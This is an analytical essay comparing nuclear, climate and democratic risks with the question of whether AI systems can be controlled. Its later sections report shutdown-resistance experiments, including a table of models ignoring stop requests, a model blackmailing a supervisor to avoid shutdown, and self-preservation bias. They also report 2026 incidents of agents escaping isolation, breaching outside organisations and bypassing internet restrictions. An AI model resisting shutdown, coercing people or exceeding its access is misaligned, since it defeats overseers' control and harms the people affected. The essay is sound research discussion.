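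The world's total number of nuclear warheads is still falling, but only because the United States and Russia are dismantling warheads they retired long ago. Kristensen and Korda's *World nuclear forces* (2026) puts the number available for use at 9,745, about 130 more than a year earlier. Part of that rise reflects a new assessment of Russia's forces, but the upward trend is clear. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026) reports that the number available for use rose in 2025 for the ninth year running.

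Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control* quotes Trump as saying in Shenzhen, "Once you have the nuclear weapons, it's very hard not to have them." It is hard for a country to give up all its nuclear weapons while a rival keeps some, but it can evidently give up most of them, as the United States has cut its stockpile by nearly 90 percent since the 1960s.

James Lewis dismisses fears of AI in *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, an essay for the Washington think tank CSIS. He considers nuclear weapons the only technology that has threatened humanity's existence, and says that dismantling warheads has reduced the risk because a catastrophe on that scale would take many hundreds of bombs. That is a fair account of the 1990s, but Kristensen and Korda count 4,012 warheads deployed with missiles and aircraft, 2,100 to 2,200 of them on high alert, so there are still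 more than enough for a catastrophe by Lewis's own standard.

### Minutes to decide

Counting warheads shows whether governments control the size of their arsenals, but not whether they control the use of those weapons, where the evidence is less comforting.

In the early hours of 3 June 1980, the US Strategic Air Command received a warning that Soviet submarines had launched two missiles, then 200. The warning came from a computer at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for attacks. Its routine messages gave the number of missile launches as 000, and a fault had changed some of the zeros to twos. Bomber crews went to their aircraft and started the engines. Satellites and radars showed nothing unusual, so commanders called off the alert. The same thing happened three days later. The Pentagon blamed a chip that cost 46 cents. Seven months earlier, software that simulated a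 Soviet attack had fed into NORAD's live displays, and ten fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off, without the president aboard.

The declassified documents in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) include Defence Secretary Harold Brown's explanation to President Carter of a false alert. Engineers could not make the suspect chip fail again. Brown warned that an unrelated malfunction might cause another false alert, but he was confident that the people reading the data would prevent any irreversible action.

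During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, preventing a nuclear attack depended on fewer people. American ships were dropping practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. Washington had told Moscow about the charges, but nobody had told the submarine's officers. They had a nuclear torpedo and authority to use it without asking Moscow, and their radio antennas were damaged. According to one officer's later recollection, the captain thought war might already have begun and wanted to fire. Firing required three senior officers to agree, and one of them, Vasili Arkhipov, persuaded the captain to wait for instructions.

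Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, lists thirteen such episodes between 1962 and 2002 in *Too Close for Comfort* (2014), and warns that secrecy may be hiding others. All thirteen ended without a nuclear explosion. If each had a 1% chance of ending in nuclear war, the chance of getting through all of them would be 0.99¹³, or about 88%. If each had a 10% chance, it would be 0.9¹³, or about 25%. The good outcome is therefore about three and a half times as likely with a 1% risk as with a 10% risk. That is some evidence that the safeguards were sound, but not enough to rule out that they were poor and people were lucky.

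Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist who has studied these failures, thinks officials learned too little from them. A false alert during a crisis or a Soviet missile test could have gone much worse. In 1980, journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see American forces going on alert and put their own forces on alert, causing a chain reaction. An official said he hoped the Soviet side had equally good safeguards.

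Once someone launches a ballistic missile, nobody can recall it as they could a bomber, because operational missiles carry no mechanism for stopping them in flight. Lewis puts the flight time at under 40 minutes. A launch from a submarine near the coast might give only three to seven minutes' warning. After launch, the explosion is uncontrollable, even if both governments want to prevent it.

An escalating war is harder to classify. Leaders on both sides could in principle stop at any point. But each side may fear losing its missiles on the ground if it waits, and an attack on command centres may cut the communication lines they would need to agree to stop. Many missiles can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, so a country under attack may not know which kind is coming. SIPRI's *World nuclear forces* treats this overlap as one of the most destabilizing developments.

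Governments have also reduced their own control on purpose. In the 1980s the Soviet Union developed a system called Perimeter in case an American strike killed its leaders. If contact with them failed and nuclear bombs were going off, a few officers in a deep bunker could send launch orders to missiles in silos. Such a system is meant to make retaliation hard to prevent, because an enemy who expects retaliation is less likely to attack. But this also makes it dangerous if a war starts by mistake.

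### What happens after emissions stop

Hinton's remedy for climate change was to stop burning carbon. If emissions stopped, the surface temperature would stay roughly level, because two effects would roughly cancel. The deep ocean takes centuries to warm up, and this delayed warming would tend to raise the surface temperature. Meanwhile, the sea and the land would go on absorbing carbon dioxide, so its concentration would fall and more heat would escape to space. Many people believe that stopping emissions would come too late because decades of further warming are already unavoidable, which would be true if the concentration of carbon dioxide stayed where it is.

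The *zero emissions commitment* is the warming that would still follow after carbon dioxide emissions reach zero. *Is there warming in the pipeline?* (MacDougall, Frölicher, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimated it with 18 models. Each simulation released 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon and then cut emissions to zero. Fifty years later, the temperature had changed by −0.07°C on average, with a range from −0.36°C to +0.29°C. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) likewise concluded in 2021 that the commitment over such a period is probably less than 0.3°C in either direction. Humans have warmed the planet by about 1.4°C so far, so even the top of the range is a modest addition.

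Hinton is therefore roughly right about temperature, with some qualifications. Few of the models included carbon from thawing permafrost, which would add some warming. Smoke from coal and oil also contains particles that cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. These wash out of the air within weeks, so ending all burning at once would remove their cooling effect and cause some warming. Less methane would also leak from mines and wells, which would offset part of that warming over the following decade or two.

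"Just stop" also misdescribes what people would have to do. Fossil fuels supply about four-fifths of the world's energy and the raw material for most nitrogen fertilizer, so stopping overnight would cause a famine. The remedy is to replace them over several decades, which has worked where governments have pursued it. Britain got about 40% of its electricity from coal in 2012 and closed its last coal power station in 2024. But worldwide, emissions from fossil fuels are about two-thirds higher than in 1990.

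Stopping emissions doesn't undo the warming either. On the IPCC's central estimate, every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide raises the global temperature by about 0.45°C. Lowering it by a tenth of a degree would require removing about 220 billion tonnes from the air, nearly six years of fossil emissions at the present rate. People currently remove about 2 billion tonnes a year, almost all of it by planting and managing forests.

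Some consequences, such as sea level rise, would continue to grow even at a constant temperature, so the family on the low-lying island in the last section would still need the sea wall. The IPCC expects the sea to rise by 2 to 3 metres over the next 2,000 years if warming stops at 1.5°C, and by 2 to 6 metres if it stops at 2°C, because water expands as the deep ocean warms and ice sheets respond slowly.

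Parts of the climate may also have *tipping points*, thresholds beyond which a change feeds itself. For example, as the surface of Greenland's ice sheet melts, it sinks into warmer air and melts faster. Armstrong McKay, Staal, Abrams and colleagues (2022), in *Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points*, reviewed the evidence on sixteen possible tipping points. Their best estimate for the ice sheets of both Greenland and West Antarctica was 1.5°C of warming, with a range of about 1°C to 3°C, so nobody knows whether the world has already passed these thresholds. Greenland's ice holds enough water to raise the sea by about seven metres, though losing all of it would probably take thousands of years.

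The Greenland ice sheet melts slowly, which leaves some room for correction. Bochow, Poltronieri, Robinson and colleagues (2023) found in simulations that it could survive a period above its temperature threshold if the temperature came back down within a few centuries. Coral reefs don't have that room, because a few hot summers can kill them.

### Why the ozone layer was easier

People have brought one global atmospheric process, ozone depletion, under control. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which every country has since ratified. Its members have ended about 99% of their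 use of the substances it covers. According to a 2022 United Nations scientific assessment, ozone should return to its 1980 level by around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica.

The protocol addressed the reasons countries might have had to stay out. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that had not joined, so staying out was no longer profitable. Richer members set up a fund to help poorer ones switch to alternatives. Enforcement has worked in at least one serious case. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of a banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising for several years. Other researchers traced much of the rise to eastern China, the Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions fell again.

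Carbon dioxide is harder to control than CFCs. A handful of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, could expect to sell the substitutes. Fossil fuels come from thousands of companies and provide much of the income of some states. The costs and benefits also differ, as *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) shows by comparing the ozone and climate treaties. By the American government's figures, the ozone treaty's benefits to the United States were more than a hundred times its cost, and the country would have gained even if it had acted alone. Protecting the ozone layer was therefore hardly a collective action problem for the United States, whereas cutting carbon is one for almost every country, because most of the benefit goes to people elsewhere.

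The Montreal Protocol is evidence against the view that humanity never steers technology, since a single treaty removed a profitable and useful product from the whole world economy. It isn't evidence that the world can solve the climate problem in the same way, but one of the differences between the two cases is shrinking. The price of solar panels fell by about nine-tenths in the 2010s, so fossil fuels now have cheap substitutes too, at least for electricity.

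### Democracies that recover, and some that relapse

Countries that are becoming more autocratic often turn back. In *When autocratization is reversed*, the V-Dem researchers Nord, Angiolillo, Lundstedt and colleagues found 102 "U-turns" between 1900 and 2023, in which a decline in democracy led closely into a recovery. About 52% of all periods of decline ended this way, and 73% of those in the last thirty years. In nine out of ten U-turns, the country got back to its earlier level of democracy or a better one. In Zambia, for example, President Edgar Lungu's government had harassed opponents and closed a newspaper, but he lost the 2021 election by a wide margin and left office.

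An earlier V-Dem study, *How democracies prevail* (Boese, Edgell, Hellmeier and colleagues, 2021), is much less reassuring than these figures. It found that once a democracy has begun a serious decline, only about one in five avoids breaking down into autocracy. Both results can be true, because a U-turn may come after the breakdown, and because V-Dem's periods of decline include autocracies that became harsher. A country that loses its democracy and regains it ten years later counts as a U-turn, even though its people spent those years under autocracy.

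Democratic recoveries may also be fragile. Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr argue in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (2025) that after most of the recent recoveries, democracy soon began to decline again. One reason is that a new government inherits the damage the old one did to the courts and the civil service. After Poland's opposition won the 2023 election, it faced a constitutional court full of the previous government's appointees and a president who could veto its reforms.

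Democratic decline differs from the other dangers because it damages the means of controlling them. A society uses elections, courts and newspapers to find out that a policy is failing and to remove the people responsible. A government that has silenced its climate scientists or its critics in the army is less likely to notice its mistakes, and nobody can vote it out when it makes them. In the terms of Chin and colleagues, democratic decline weakens both the sensing and the intervening parts of the control loop.

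Democracy makes it easier to correct errors, but it doesn't ensure that anyone will, and undemocratic governments sometimes correct them too. Gorbachev led a one-party state when he agreed to destroy missiles, and South Africa gave up its bombs while most of its people had no vote. China, a closed autocracy on V-Dem's scale, makes most of the world's solar panels, while some well-established democracies have done little about their emissions for decades.

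Timur Kuran's *Now Out of Never* (1991) describes how people who hate a regime hide it because protesting alone is dangerous, so each underestimates how many others would join in. This silence is often an obstacle to removing an established autocracy. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig in East Germany, too many for the police to stop without a massacre. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. A government that could watch every conversation might prevent such a crowd from forming, so past recoveries from autocracy are weaker evidence about the future than their number suggests.

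### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why societies so often act late. While a technology is new, people could easily change it, but they can't yet tell what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, factories, laws and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. This is called *lock-in*, the process by which a choice becomes hard or impossible to reverse as other things come to depend on it.

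When people built coal plants in 1900, there was no climate treaty to restrict them. Tong, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2019) calculated that the power stations, factories, vehicles and other equipment already in existence would emit about 658 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide if used as usual until they wore out. At 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes, this equipment alone would add another 0.3°C of warming. Owners could scrap it early, so the obstacle to avoiding this warming is cost. Control becomes impossible only when the extra warming pushes something like an ice sheet past the point of recovery.

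But people sometimes miss the early chance even when they know the danger. In 1925, two years after leaded petrol went on sale in the United States, public health specialists warned that it would poison people. American authorities let the sales continue, and carmakers designed engines for the fuel. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. The dangers of nuclear weapons were even plainer. In 1946, the United States was the only country that had them, with about nine bombs, and it proposed putting atomic energy under an international authority. The Soviet Union objected to giving up its own programme before the Americans had given up their weapons, and it tested a bomb in 1949. Nine states now have nuclear weapons.

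People who act early can therefore make the wrong choice even when they know enough, contrary to what Collingridge's dilemma implies. In 1925 and 1946 they had good warnings and still let the chance go. Collingridge's practical advice holds up better. Since nobody can foresee every harm, he recommended choosing technologies whose mistakes are quick to detect and cheap to correct, and keeping alternatives available. For example, a city can move away from cars more easily if it has kept its tram lines than if it has built over them.

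### Which failure, at which stage

As each of the three dangers develops, the obstacle to controlling it changes between unwillingness, a collective action problem and inability.

| Danger | Stage | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Building and keeping arsenals | Mostly a collective action problem |
| Nuclear weapons | A war that is escalating | A collective action problem with minutes to solve it, close to inability |
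| Nuclear weapons | Missiles in flight | Inability |
| Climate change | Emitting carbon dioxide | Partly unwillingness, partly a collective action problem |
| Climate change | Sea-level rise from past warming | Inability to stop it for centuries, though people can limit it |
| Climate change | An ice sheet past its threshold | Inability, unless people cool the planet in time |
| Democratic decline | Elected leaders weakening courts and the press | Often unwillingness among allies who could stop them |
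| Democratic decline | An established autocracy | A collective action problem that the rulers work to maintain |

A government could take some steps on its nuclear arsenal by itself. Some critics want the United States to take its land-based missiles off high alert, which would give it more time to recognize a false alarm. Defenders of the alert answer that missiles on the ground are easy targets. If the critics are right, the United States could take the missiles off alert and is unwilling to. But a state cannot safely disarm completely on its own while its rivals are armed.

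Early in a democratic decline, a leader's own party and judges are often the people best placed to stop it. When President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law in December 2024, members of his own party joined the opposition in parliament to vote it down within hours. Elsewhere, parties have gone along with similar moves because they hoped to benefit. Even at later stages, it is not clear that people are unable to reverse the decline. Long dictatorships have fallen, in Spain and Portugal after about four decades and in the Soviet Union after about seven.

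These cases therefore support the claim that AI risk is nothing new more than Hinton's contrast suggests. Humanity already lives with processes that nobody could stop once they had begun, and a nuclear war could become unstoppable within an hour. But in every case people knew years or decades beforehand of measures that would work, such as cutting arsenals, replacing coal or defending a court. Where they used such measures, as they did to protect the ozone layer and to reduce the number of nuclear warheads in the 1990s, the danger shrank.

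## Can AI systems be controlled? Proofs, laboratory tests and incidents

Hinton doubts that anyone knows how to control advanced AI systems. Nobody can run an experiment on a superintelligence, so the evidence is indirect. Computer scientists have offered proofs, philosophers have argued about what a capable machine would aim for, and researchers have tested whether current models let people switch them off. In several incidents in 2026, AI agents also got out of the environments their developers had set up. An *agent* is a system that works through a long task by itself, for example by writing and running code.

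### No checker can catch every harmful program

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) make the most sweeping claim, arguing in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that total containment is impossible in principle. They imagine keeping a superintelligent program locked up until a procedure establishes that it is harmless, and they prove that no procedure could determine whether a program is harmless for every possible program.

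Their proof builds on a 1936 result by Alan Turing, who proved that no general procedure can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will stop or run forever. Computer scientists call this task the *halting problem*. Suppose a general procedure for it existed. A programmer could then write a program that runs the procedure on its own code and does the opposite of what the procedure predicts. It would run forever if the procedure predicted that it would stop, and stop otherwise. The prediction would be wrong either way, so the procedure can't exist.

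Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect harm checker would solve the halting problem:

1. Suppose that a procedure called Harm can take any program and any input and always say correctly whether running them would harm people.
2. Pick any program T and any input I. Write a new program that first runs T on I in isolation and then, if T ever finishes, does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people if T stops, and harms nobody if T runs forever.
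4. Applying Harm to the new program would therefore reveal whether T stops.
5. This would work for every T and I, which Turing proved impossible. So Harm can't exist.

To apply this result to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues also assume that it could run any program, on data as complex as the state of the world, and that at least one thing it could do would harm people. A guard that let it act only when the results were harmless would then have to judge arbitrary programs for harm, which they have just shown to be impossible.

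The proof is sound, but it rules out only a procedure that gives the right answer for every program. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) made this objection soon after the paper appeared. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) compares the problem to mathematics, where no procedure can settle every statement but anyone can learn a proof of Pythagoras' theorem. Engineers have likewise proved that particular pieces of software, including an operating system, do what their designers intended. Even *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which considers powerful AI impossible to contain, notes that the proof covers only arbitrary programs.

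A checker can also escape the contradiction if it may answer "don't know". If it approved only the programs it could prove safe, it would never approve a dangerous one, and it wouldn't have to solve the halting problem. But it would also reject many safe and useful programs, and the practical question is whether it would approve anything as capable as a superintelligence.

Alfonseca and colleagues accept that engineers can verify restricted kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains. But they expect people to want superintelligence for epidemics, poverty and climate change, and they think these problems are too open-ended for such restrictions. CSER replies that designers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs, since the problems people care about aren't arbitrary. Both sides are guessing, because nobody knows what internal design a superintelligence would need.

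The argument may also prove too much. As Turing observed, a patient person with pencil and paper could carry out the steps of any program, so by the same reasoning nobody could contain a human being. The reasoning also applies to ordinary software. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, an early version of the paper, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) point out that nobody can prove that opening an app won't set off a chain of events that ends in nuclear war, and people use their phones anyway. They doubt that this practical confidence would carry over to a superintelligence.

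The published version allows for approximate checks, whose error rate could be arbitrarily small but never zero. If the errors are random, a check that misses one dangerous program in a million would be better than most safety measures people rely on. But an intelligent program trying to get past the check could look for the cases it misses, much as Turing's contrary program does, and the average error rate would then be a poor guide to the danger.

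### Building the control in

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept the impossibility result and ask what people can still build. Their simplest design puts a second program, a judge, between the AI and the world. The judge checks each output, and if it rejects one, the system sends out a harmless default instead. As long as both programs always finish, no output the judge rejects can reach the world, and nobody has to predict what the AI will do.

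One difficulty is writing the judge, which has to recognize harmful outputs even though an ordinary-looking email or line of code can be a step in a harmful plan. Testing every possible case in advance isn't feasible either, because an input of just 300 bits, or about 40 characters of text, has 2³⁰⁰ possible values, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

It is fairly easy to have a judge check the output of a language model that answers one question and stops. Agents add another difficulty because they repeatedly feed their own outputs back in as inputs. An agent may therefore never stop, and a guarantee about each output doesn't cover the combined effect of a thousand outputs. Melo and colleagues suggest a hard limit on the number of steps an agent can take before it must halt. This would restrict what the agent could do, and they stress that it would only make the system's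 safety possible to check, not make the system safe.

So the impossibility proof gives little support to the claim that AI is uncontrollable. It applies to systems of any level of capability, as no experiment can, but it rules out only a perfect check on arbitrary programs. Chin and colleagues define control as reliably achieving one's goals, which doesn't require perfection. The proof is more relevant to how companies make AI now. They train a model and examine it afterwards, and nobody wrote its billions of internal numbers by hand or can work out its behaviour from them. For the people checking it, such a model is closer to an arbitrary program than to train-scheduling software. Melo and colleagues conclude that safety guarantees should come from a system's design instead of being added after training, but no company has built a leading language model that way.

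### Would most goals lead a machine to resist?

Even if people can't verify a system, they might still be able to correct it when something goes wrong. The best-known argument against this starts from the observation that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without interruptions. A machine that sorts letters will sort fewer if someone unplugs it, so preventing this would serve its goal, even if nobody gave it any desire to survive. Philosophers call such intermediate aims *instrumentally convergent*, because agents with very different final goals would all have reason to pursue them.

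The philosopher Joe Carlsmith lays this out in six steps. He argues that by 2070, it will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that plan and act, and that people will have strong incentives to build them. Systems with the intended goals will be much harder to build than systems with the wrong goals that still look attractive to use. Some of the systems with the wrong goals will seek power over humans. Their power-seeking will grow until humanity has lost all power, which would be an existential catastrophe.

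The argument depends on all six steps. If each has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the probability that all six are true is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. At 50% each, it is 1.6%. If losing all power is as bad as everyone dying, 26% is about nine times the 2.9% break-even probability calculated earlier for fossil fuels, and 1.6% is below it. Fairly modest disagreements about the steps can therefore reverse the comparison with present dangers.

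In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, David Thorstad (2026) disputes the third and fourth steps. He argues that people who appeal to instrumental convergence shift between claims of very different strength. Even if power would help with many goals, agents with those goals may not pursue it, because they usually have other goals as well. Thorstad would find more money useful, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument depends on a still stronger claim, that many agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

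In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to give the argument a mathematical basis. In a simplified example, an agent can either shut down or enter a room and settle in one of three places there, and it always chooses the outcome with the highest reward. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the four outcomes. Shutdown gets the highest reward in six of them, so the agent avoids it in the other 18. If the room had more places, the agent would avoid shutdown in a larger share of cases. Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this, in which most ways of shuffling the rewards favour keeping more options open.

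Thorstad replies with a thought experiment he calls Dreamland. He adds twelve outcomes to the example, for a total of sixteen, and in each new outcome the agent harmlessly counts sheep forever. One of these sheep-counting outcomes gets the highest reward in three-quarters of the assignments. By the same reasoning, we should expect most agents to choose counting sheep, and designers could make AI safe by giving it the chance to do so. If that seems silly because a sensible agent would regard all the sheep-counting outcomes as much the same, then counting outcomes is also a poor way to predict what agents will do about shutdown.

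He also objects that the values produced by training aren't random. There are many more ways to harm an old woman crossing the street than to help her, but it isn't luck that he would rather help. I think this is more damaging than Dreamland, because it applies to any argument based on the number of possible goals that leaves out where real goals come from.

However, the question then becomes what training produces. Companies reward agents for finishing long tasks despite obstacles, and a shutdown is an obstacle, so an agent could learn to work around interruptions without any of the random goals in Turner's model. Thorstad is more optimistic about training, partly because language models understand morality well. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer faster, and it refused for sensible reasons. That is weak evidence, because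 a model that can state the right rule in a conversation may not follow it as an agent in the middle of a long task.

Another theorem, by Elliott Thornley, shows that under six assumptions, an agent will try to stop anyone from pressing its shutdown button if it expects that staying on would better satisfy its preferences. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, David Thorstad (2026) points out that one of the assumptions is that the agent cares only about what happens after any tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself. An agent that was averse to tampering would not satisfy that assumption. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, who would rather eat the revolting things he finds on walks but drops them when told to. The theorem is therefore compatible with a controllable machine, and it suggests that designers could aim for an aversion to tampering. They would still need to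 know whether training had produced the aversion, and whether it would last as the system became more capable.

These arguments are the only evidence here that deals directly with machines much more capable than today's, since a cleverer agent should be better at noticing that staying switched on is useful. But they don't provide a probability. Thorstad has shown that disempowerment doesn't follow from a few uncontroversial premises about goals. He hasn't shown that it is unlikely, and he claims only that the leading arguments for it fail.

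### Palisade's shutdown tests

In 2025 Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested whether models would let themselves be switched off. They gave thirteen leading models a series of simple maths problems. Partway through, they warned each model that asking for the next problem would shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it interfered with the shutdown and went on to further problems.

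According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs when they had not been told to accept it. When the researchers added an instruction to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A clearer instruction lowered Grok 4's rate to 67%, and telling it that shutdown took priority over any other instruction lowered the rate to 2%.

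Researchers at Google DeepMind then looked for the cause in the written reasoning of the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They found that the model was trying to finish the maths, which the user had also asked for, and that its reasoning often raised the possibility that the warning was part of the puzzle. So they rewrote the instructions to say that shutdown came first and to explain how to comply. Gemini, o3 and the smaller o4-mini then complied every time, even when told that a newer model would replace them. The researchers concluded that ambiguous instructions explained the behaviour better than a drive to survive.

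In December 2025, a participant in a one-week project run by BlueDot, which offers AI safety courses, repeated both experiments on o4-mini. The model resisted in about 15 of 100 runs with Palisade's instructions, compared with 23.4% in Palisade's own test, and never resisted with instructions modelled on DeepMind's. A hundred runs are too few to show that the true rate is zero, since a model that resists 3% of the time would have about a one-in-twenty chance of never resisting in 100 runs.

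If clearer instructions are enough, then people have a working means of control and only need to use it, so these systems are uncontrolled rather than uncontrollable. I think that is broadly right for this test. But DeepMind didn't try its instructions on Grok 4, the model that had resisted most. Palisade's request to allow a shutdown also wasn't especially obscure, and people given a similar request don't usually obstruct it. Nor can developers write an explicit rule for every conflict an agent might face.

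A model that interferes with a shutdown to finish its arithmetic is as hard to stop as one that does so to survive. The dispute about motives matters mainly for choosing a remedy. Better instructions may fix confusion about priorities, but they probably wouldn't fix a settled aim acquired in training.

Thorstad gives four reasons for not concluding much about catastrophes from Palisade's results. No model in the test was about to cause serious harm, the results came from a single study of a single task, most of the stubborn resistance came from one model, and clearer instructions reduced resistance. He is right that maths problems are a long way from a catastrophe. But no ethical experiment could put a model in a position to cause a real one, so accepting his first reason would mean discounting almost any laboratory evidence, including evidence that models behave well.

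His second reason has become weaker, because there are now other studies and not all of them involve maths. In one that he also discusses, Anthropic gave its model Claude 4 fictional company emails from which it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model tried to blackmail the supervisor. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that most of the models it covers were biased towards keeping themselves in use over a better replacement, particularly when the replacement was only slightly better. But one of Anthropic's Sonnet models, which was capable, showed this bias at a rate of just 3.5%, so the bias doesn't seem to come automatically with capability.

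### Stop requests in the middle of real work

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), published in October 2026, reports a larger test. The researchers inserted a request to stop into recordings of agents at work and observed how seven recent models responded. They used 50 tasks from each of two programming benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and 50 recorded sessions in which real developers had worked with an agent. They tested each model with six versions of the request, inserted at ten points in each recording, for a total of 63,000 tests.

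An agent has reason to check who sent a message telling it to stop, because attackers can plant false instructions in files and websites. Biyani and colleagues therefore let the models check a digital signature before deciding whether to comply. With this check available, the models failed to comply in 0.8% of the tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% in the developers' sessions.

The researchers had earlier run the same requests without any way to verify them. They also hid false stop requests in data that the agents read, and the correct response to these is to carry on. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench.

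| Model | Failed to stop, request verifiable | Failed to stop, request not verifiable | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

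When requests to stop aren't signed, models that readily stop for their operators tend to stop for impostors too. Anthropic's Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the genuine requests when it couldn't verify them and none when it could. Much of what looks like resistance is probably reasonable caution about unverified requests, and signatures are a known remedy.

They aren't a complete remedy. In the developers' sessions, about 61% of the failures came after the model had checked the request and learned that it was genuine. These failures made up a little under 1% of all the tests in those sessions. Some models gave unfinished work as their reason. Kimi received a budget warning that included an order to stop, and responded, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Nearly a fifth of the failures in the developers' sessions were less worrying than they sound, because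 the model agreed to stop but chose the option for postponing.

These results count against the idea that resistance simply grows with capability. The most capable models in Palisade's study resisted most, but in the newer tests Qwen 3.8 27B, a fairly small model that anyone can download, had the highest rate on Terminal-Bench, and leading commercial models had the lowest rates. Grok 4.6 hardly ever ignored a verifiable request, whereas the older Grok 4 had resisted more than any other model in Palisade's study. The tests differ too much to compare directly, but it looks as though developers can reduce this behaviour when they try.

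It is harder to draw conclusions about future systems, because a model that recognizes a test may behave better in it than it would elsewhere, and more capable models should be better at recognizing tests. Biyani and colleagues found that tests built from the developers' sessions were harder to recognize as tests than those built from benchmarks. That helps, but good results will become less informative if models get better at distinguishing tests from real use. The experiments were also limited in what they measured. Biyani and colleagues tested whether a model obeys a request, and Palisade tested whether it interferes with a shutdown script inside its own test environment. In both cases, the researchers could have ended the run from outside at any time.

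### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its agents could break into computer systems, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* in August. According to METR, OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board nobody had authorized. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

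OpenAI first tried to control its agents by isolating them, and the isolation failed. It could then have switched them off, but it didn't use this working means of control because it didn't know that it needed to. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). In Chin and colleagues' terms, the sensing part of the control loop had broken down.

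The OpenAI incident looks much more like a failure to use known means of supervision than an inability to supervise. A defender of OpenAI could say that nobody can supervise so much activity, since reading 70,000 messages at a minute each would take one person about seven months of full-time work. But software can watch for messages on an unauthorized board, and a single one should have been enough to raise an alarm.

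The incidents at Anthropic fit that description even better. On 30 July the company disclosed that three of its models, Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and one for internal use, had breached three real organisations during security tests, in some cases as early as April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) reports that a malicious software package made by Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems, and that the tests were misconfigured. Setting up a test network correctly is a routine skill. The company disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*.

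Another incident at OpenAI is harder to blame on carelessness, because the company already had strong reason to take containment seriously. On 20 September, two months after OpenAI learned about the Hugging Face incident, an agent in training got around a restriction on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. Press Trust of India reports in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) that OpenAI stopped the training run and then paused other work on its most capable models. Associated Press reported the same month that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government websites over the summer.

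A stricter measure was still available, since an agent on a machine with no network connection can't reach a chatbot or a government website. Companies avoid this because agents need outside tools and information for much of their work, and customers want agents that can use the internet. So the incident resulted partly from a choice to accept some risk in return for usefulness. It also suggests that nobody yet knows how to give a capable agent access to part of the internet and be sure it will stay within that part.

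In the July break-ins, the agents at Hugging Face gained access to systems outside their task because it seemed useful for the task. People who worry about power-seeking had predicted this in general terms, so it supports the modest version of their argument. There is no sign that the agents wanted to disempower anyone, so it doesn't answer Thorstad's objection to the catastrophic version. The evidence is also limited because the agents were taking part in hacking tests. Breaking into the wrong computer is a small step for an agent whose job is to break into computers, and we can't infer that an agent that books flights would do the same.

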